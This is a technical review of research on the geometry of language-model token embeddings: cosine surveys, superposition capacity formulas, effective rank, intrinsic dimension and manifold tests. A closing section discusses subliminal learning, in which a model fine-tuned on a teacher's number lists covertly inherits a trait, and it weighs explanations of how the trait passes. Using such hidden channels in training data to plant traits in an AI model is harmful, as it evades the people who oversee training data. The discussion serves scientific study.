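Guha's models fall into two classes, 31 with cosine values below 0.1 and 14 with values above 0.2. Weight tying explains most of this split. Twelve of the 14 high models have tied tables, and the only tied models in the low class are three large Gemmas. Width explains it less well, since Qwen 3 30B A3B is narrower than Qwen 3 4B but is in the low class. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa as tied, so Luisto mostly sampled tied tables, which usually have high cosines in Guha's survey too.

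In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained small models of three sizes with and without tied input and output tables. The separate output tables had even higher average cosines than the tied tables. This is evidence against Guha's suggestion that tying discourages near-orthogonality because one table has to serve two purposes. High cosines seem instead to come from using a table for output, as one would expect if Adam pushes all output rows in a common direction. A survey of only the input tables of untied models therefore misses them.

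Tying doesn't fully explain which models have high values, since the two GPT OSS models have high values with separate tables and the large Gemmas have low values with tied ones. The gap between the classes may also be due to Guha's choice of models. RoBERTa base and two of Luisto's T5 models have values between 0.13 and 0.18, so the classes could be the two ends of a continuous range.

Neither survey centres its vectors by subtracting the mean row. Centring would remove the disagreement about averages, which comes from the mean rows, but the cosines would still be spread out. GPT-2's pairwise cosines have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. If every row contained the same share of the mean direction, centring would raise the standard deviation to 0.054 / (1 − 0.27) = 0.074 and lower μ + 2σ from 0.38 to about 0.15. The true value could be lower, since some of the original spread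 probably comes from rows containing different shares. Most of the gap between GPT-2 and the low class therefore comes from GPT-2's shared direction.

### From cosines to a limit on features

Networks appear to use superposition, representing more features (such as a topic or a grammatical property) than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions. Guha uses the cosine similarities between embeddings to estimate how many such directions a model can fit.

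The argument treats μ + 2σ as ε, the largest overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions, and assumes that features obey the same limit as token embeddings. It then asks how many directions fit into *d* dimensions if no pair overlaps by more than ε. To find out, Guha used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions, recorded the largest remaining cosine, and fitted the formula

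k ≤ d × exp(dε² / 1.293).

A refined version with four fitted constants gives Llama 2 7B, whose ε is 0.0645, room for about 40 million directions.

In the formula, ε is the largest cosine between any two vectors, but the value used for the embedding table is two standard deviations above the mean cosine. If the cosines are roughly normal, 2.3% of pairs exceed that value. Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens form 512 million pairs, so about 12 million would be above its ε of 0.0645. A table of random vectors of the same size would have only about 9,000 pairs above 0.0645. By this count, the trained embeddings overlap more than random vectors do, contrary to Guha's conclusion that training packs them more efficiently than chance.

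The estimate also rises as a table's vectors become less orthogonal. For an untrained table, ε is 2/√d and the formula gives 22*d*, or about 90,000 directions at Llama 2 7B's width. For the trained model it gives 40 million, more than 400 times as many, only because the token vectors became more alike. Strengthening the shared direction would increase the estimate further without making any two features easier to distinguish.

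Chance also explains much of Guha's finding that larger models have embeddings closer to orthogonal, because cosines between random vectors also get closer to zero as width increases. Relative to the random level, μ + 2σ rises with model size, from 1.4 times in TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.0 times in Llama 3.1 70B and 3.1 times in Llama 3.1 405B.

Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic, that features may not share the geometry of embeddings, and that the absolute numbers are unreliable. For Llama 2 7B, the simple formula gives 2.2 billion directions, 54 times as many as the refined one, although both formulas fit the simulated vectors almost perfectly. Both results are also far outside the simulated range of 32,000 vectors.

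Exact mathematical bounds are little help for estimating how many nearly orthogonal directions fit at these widths. Luisto shows that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual theoretical argument for superposition, guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions even if cosines of up to a third are allowed, far fewer than the 768 orthogonal directions given by the coordinate axes. An upper bound based on the surface area of a sphere allows more than 10¹³⁴ directions with cosines of up to 0.1. Luisto's simulations suggest that at least several thousand are achievable.

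The largest overlap may be the wrong quantity to limit. Suppose a hidden state contains *n* other features of equal strength, each overlapping the feature being measured by ε with a random sign. Together they add an error of about ε√n to the measurement. With ε = 0.0645, the error is as large as the signal once about 240 other features are active. The number of features a model can use therefore depends on how many are active at once, which the formula leaves out.

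The average squared cosine has a firmer lower limit. The matrix of cosines between *k* vectors in *d* dimensions has eigenvalues that add up to *k*, and at most *d* of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared cosines, is therefore at least k²/d, so the average over the k² entries is at least 1/d. Random vectors already reach this minimum when there are many more vectors than dimensions, so adding more barely changes the average. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that interference falls in proportion to 1/d in a toy model and that four families of open models match its predictions. On this account, a wider model has less interference between features, but there is no fixed maximum number of features it can hold.

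### Effective rank counts directions across a whole table

Cosines compare two rows at a time, while effective rank describes the table as a whole. Kulkarni and colleagues compute it from the table's singular values σₖ, which measure how much of the table lies along each of its main directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one is much larger than the others, the effective rank is closer to 1. Dividing the effective rank by the width turns it into a percentage.

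They measured the output tables of 108 models built like OLMo, with widths of 64 to 768. The next table shows the models they trained both with and without tying. The last column is calculated for comparison, assuming that all rows have the same length, one shared direction produces the whole average cosine, and everything else is spread evenly over the remaining dimensions.

| Width | Tables | Average cosine | Effective rank (%) | Calculated from the cosine (%) |
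|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | separate | 0.91 | 49 | 55 |
| 64 | tied | 0.87 | 56 | 62 |
| 384 | separate | 0.79 | 74 | 79 |
| 384 | tied | 0.69 | 81 | 85 |
| 768 | separate | 0.66 | 85 | 88 |
| 768 | tied | 0.56 | 88 | 91 |

Token embeddings can have an average cosine of 0.79 and still substantially use three quarters of their dimensions. The calculated values are only 3 to 6 points too high, so a single shared direction can explain most of the differences in effective rank between these models.

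Earlier work on Pythia linked low effective rank in the output table to poor performance. Across the 108 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, but it shrank to −0.26 after Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for training settings. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised effective rank without reliably improving the model. Among models of one size with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%.

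In small Pythia models, loss rises late in training. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank dropped sharply at the same time. An OLMo-style model with nearly the same configuration showed neither change. Another OLMo-style model, trained on less text with small batches, ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss didn't rise, so low effective rank is not enough to make loss rise. This would be expected if the low rank mostly reflects the shared direction, because softmax cancels that direction in an untied output table.

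### High rank with low local dimension

Local dimension describes how many directions lead from a token to its near neighbours, and it can be low in a table with high effective rank. Suppose we place each number from 0 to 999 on 50 circles, each with its own two dimensions. Counting from 0 to 999 goes once around the first circle, twice around the second, and so on. The table uses all 100 dimensions equally, so its effective rank is 100. But the numbers all lie on one closed curve. The only way to move from 500 to a near neighbour is up or down the number line, so the local dimension is 1.

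*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, whose width is 1,024, the count was 508 for "56", whose neighbours are mostly other numbers, and 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little in common. A random vector had a count of 605, so even the count for "56" was only 16% below chance, though the paper describes such values as low. The counts also depend on how many neighbours are included. In the example with circles, 1,200 neighbours would include all the numbers, and the count would be about 95 instead of 1.

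The same study compared neighbourhoods between models by writing each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. Most tokens had very similar weights in models of the same family, even where the cosines between all pairs of tokens correlated poorly between models, as in Gemma 2 and the untied input tables of Llama 3. When most cosines are close to zero, a correlation over all pairs may mostly compare noise, while the nearest neighbours are the pairs with a real relationship.

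Another family of methods estimates dimension using only the distances to the nearest neighbours. If points fill a *D*-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance *r* grows as rᴰ. The logarithm of the ratio between the distances to the second and first neighbours then averages 1/D. A typical ratio of 1.1 suggests about ten dimensions, and a ratio much closer to 1 suggests many more.

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) used a five-neighbour version of this method. Its estimates rose with model size, from 25 in Pythia-410M to 122 in Pythia-12B. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reproduced these numbers and traced the rise to a few hundred unusually short rows.

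Two orthogonal rows of length 1 are √2, or about 1.41, apart, but each is only about 1 away from a row near the origin. The nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore short rows, all at nearly the same distance. The ratios of these distances are close to 1, so the method gives a high dimension that does not reflect how the tokens are arranged.

After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows, the dimension estimates for six Pythia models were between 9.5 and 17. Removing a random tenth from the tables tested slightly raised most estimates. In Pythia-160M, putting back a quarter of the short rows raised the estimate almost to its original, inflated value.

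Scaling every row to length 1 worked almost as well as removing the short rows. This scaling amounts to using cosine similarity, which here reveals structure that ordinary distance hides. Scaling failed in GLM-4.7, where 485 nearly zero rows all point the same way. These rows all ended up at a single point, which became the nearest neighbour of many tokens.

### Testing for a smooth surface

A single local dimension makes sense only if the embeddings lie near a smooth surface, or manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, test this for each token separately. They count the other tokens within a given radius and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. If the embeddings lie near a smooth surface, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence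 against such a surface.

They also test a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at different scales. For example, on a long, narrow strip of paper, small circles grow in two dimensions, but a circle wider than the strip can only grow lengthwise, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle, the slope can decrease with radius but never increase, so they reject this structure if the slope increases.

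At a significance level of 0.001, the test rejected a smooth surface around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma 7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254. It rejected the fibre bundle much less often, 19 times in GPT-2 and never in Pythia. Some of the tokens, such as "monitor" and "affect", have several meanings or grammatical roles, so Robinson and colleagues suggested that ambiguity causes the irregularities.

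These counts are close to what chance would produce. At a level of 0.001, about 50 false rejections are expected in each of GPT-2 and Pythia, and about 32 in each of Llemma and Mistral. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, which should make false rejections much rarer. The smallest p-value in GPT-2, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, would remain significant even after a strict correction. There is therefore evidence that at least some points are irregular, but how many the tests support depends on how the correction worked.

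They also argue that local dimension varies too much between tokens for the whole embedding table to be one surface. In GPT-2, a quarter of tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less at small radii, and half had 389 or more. Quemy reran the test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and found that the short rows caused the high estimates. The accompanying table gives several estimates of GPT-2's local dimension, before and after removing the shortest tenth of its embedding rows.

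| Method | All rows | Without the shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours, whole table | 11 | 11 |
| Five nearest neighbours, whole table | 15 | 13 |
| Twenty nearest neighbours, median token | 52 | 24 |
| Robinson's test at small radii, median token | 507 | 41 |
| Robinson's test at larger radii, median token | 46 | 57 |

Formal rejections fell only from three tokens to two, though about four would be expected by chance among 4,000 tokens. The short rows therefore explain the extreme variation in dimension, but not the few irregular tokens.

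Even a genuine rejection doesn't prove that the surface has a sharp point or a branch, because a smooth surface that curves very tightly would also fail the test. Robinson and colleagues set the permitted curvature by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they did not test this.

### Owls and number tokens

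According to a 2025 hypothesis called *token entanglement*, overlap between output embeddings has a practical consequence. It concerns an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

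According to the hypothesis, a model has many more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' output directions can't all be orthogonal. Making "owl" more likely therefore makes certain numbers, such as "087", slightly more likely. Those numbers then appear more often in the lists, and training on them makes "owl" more likely.

The premise is true of exact orthogonality, but unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions hardly overlap. If "owl" and "087" overlap strongly, the cause must be how training arranged them, not a lack of room. Measuring the cosine between their centred output embeddings would show whether they do.

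A small overlap could still have a detectable effect. Among 1,000 unrelated number tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to "owl" should have a cosine of about 0.05. Suppose the instruction moves the final state along the output embedding of "owl" far enough to raise the score of "owl" by 5. If the output embeddings are equally long, the score of the closest number rises by about 0.25, which makes it nearly 30% more likely relative to a typical number. Nobody would notice the difference in one short list, but it could be measured over thousands. The objection therefore refutes the argument from limited room, but entanglement could still contribute.

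Later experiments are stronger evidence against it. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the preference can pass to the second model without any general entanglement between tokens. The transfer depended mainly on the few positions in the lists where models with different favourite animals would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to pass on the preference, so the output table doesn't have to change.
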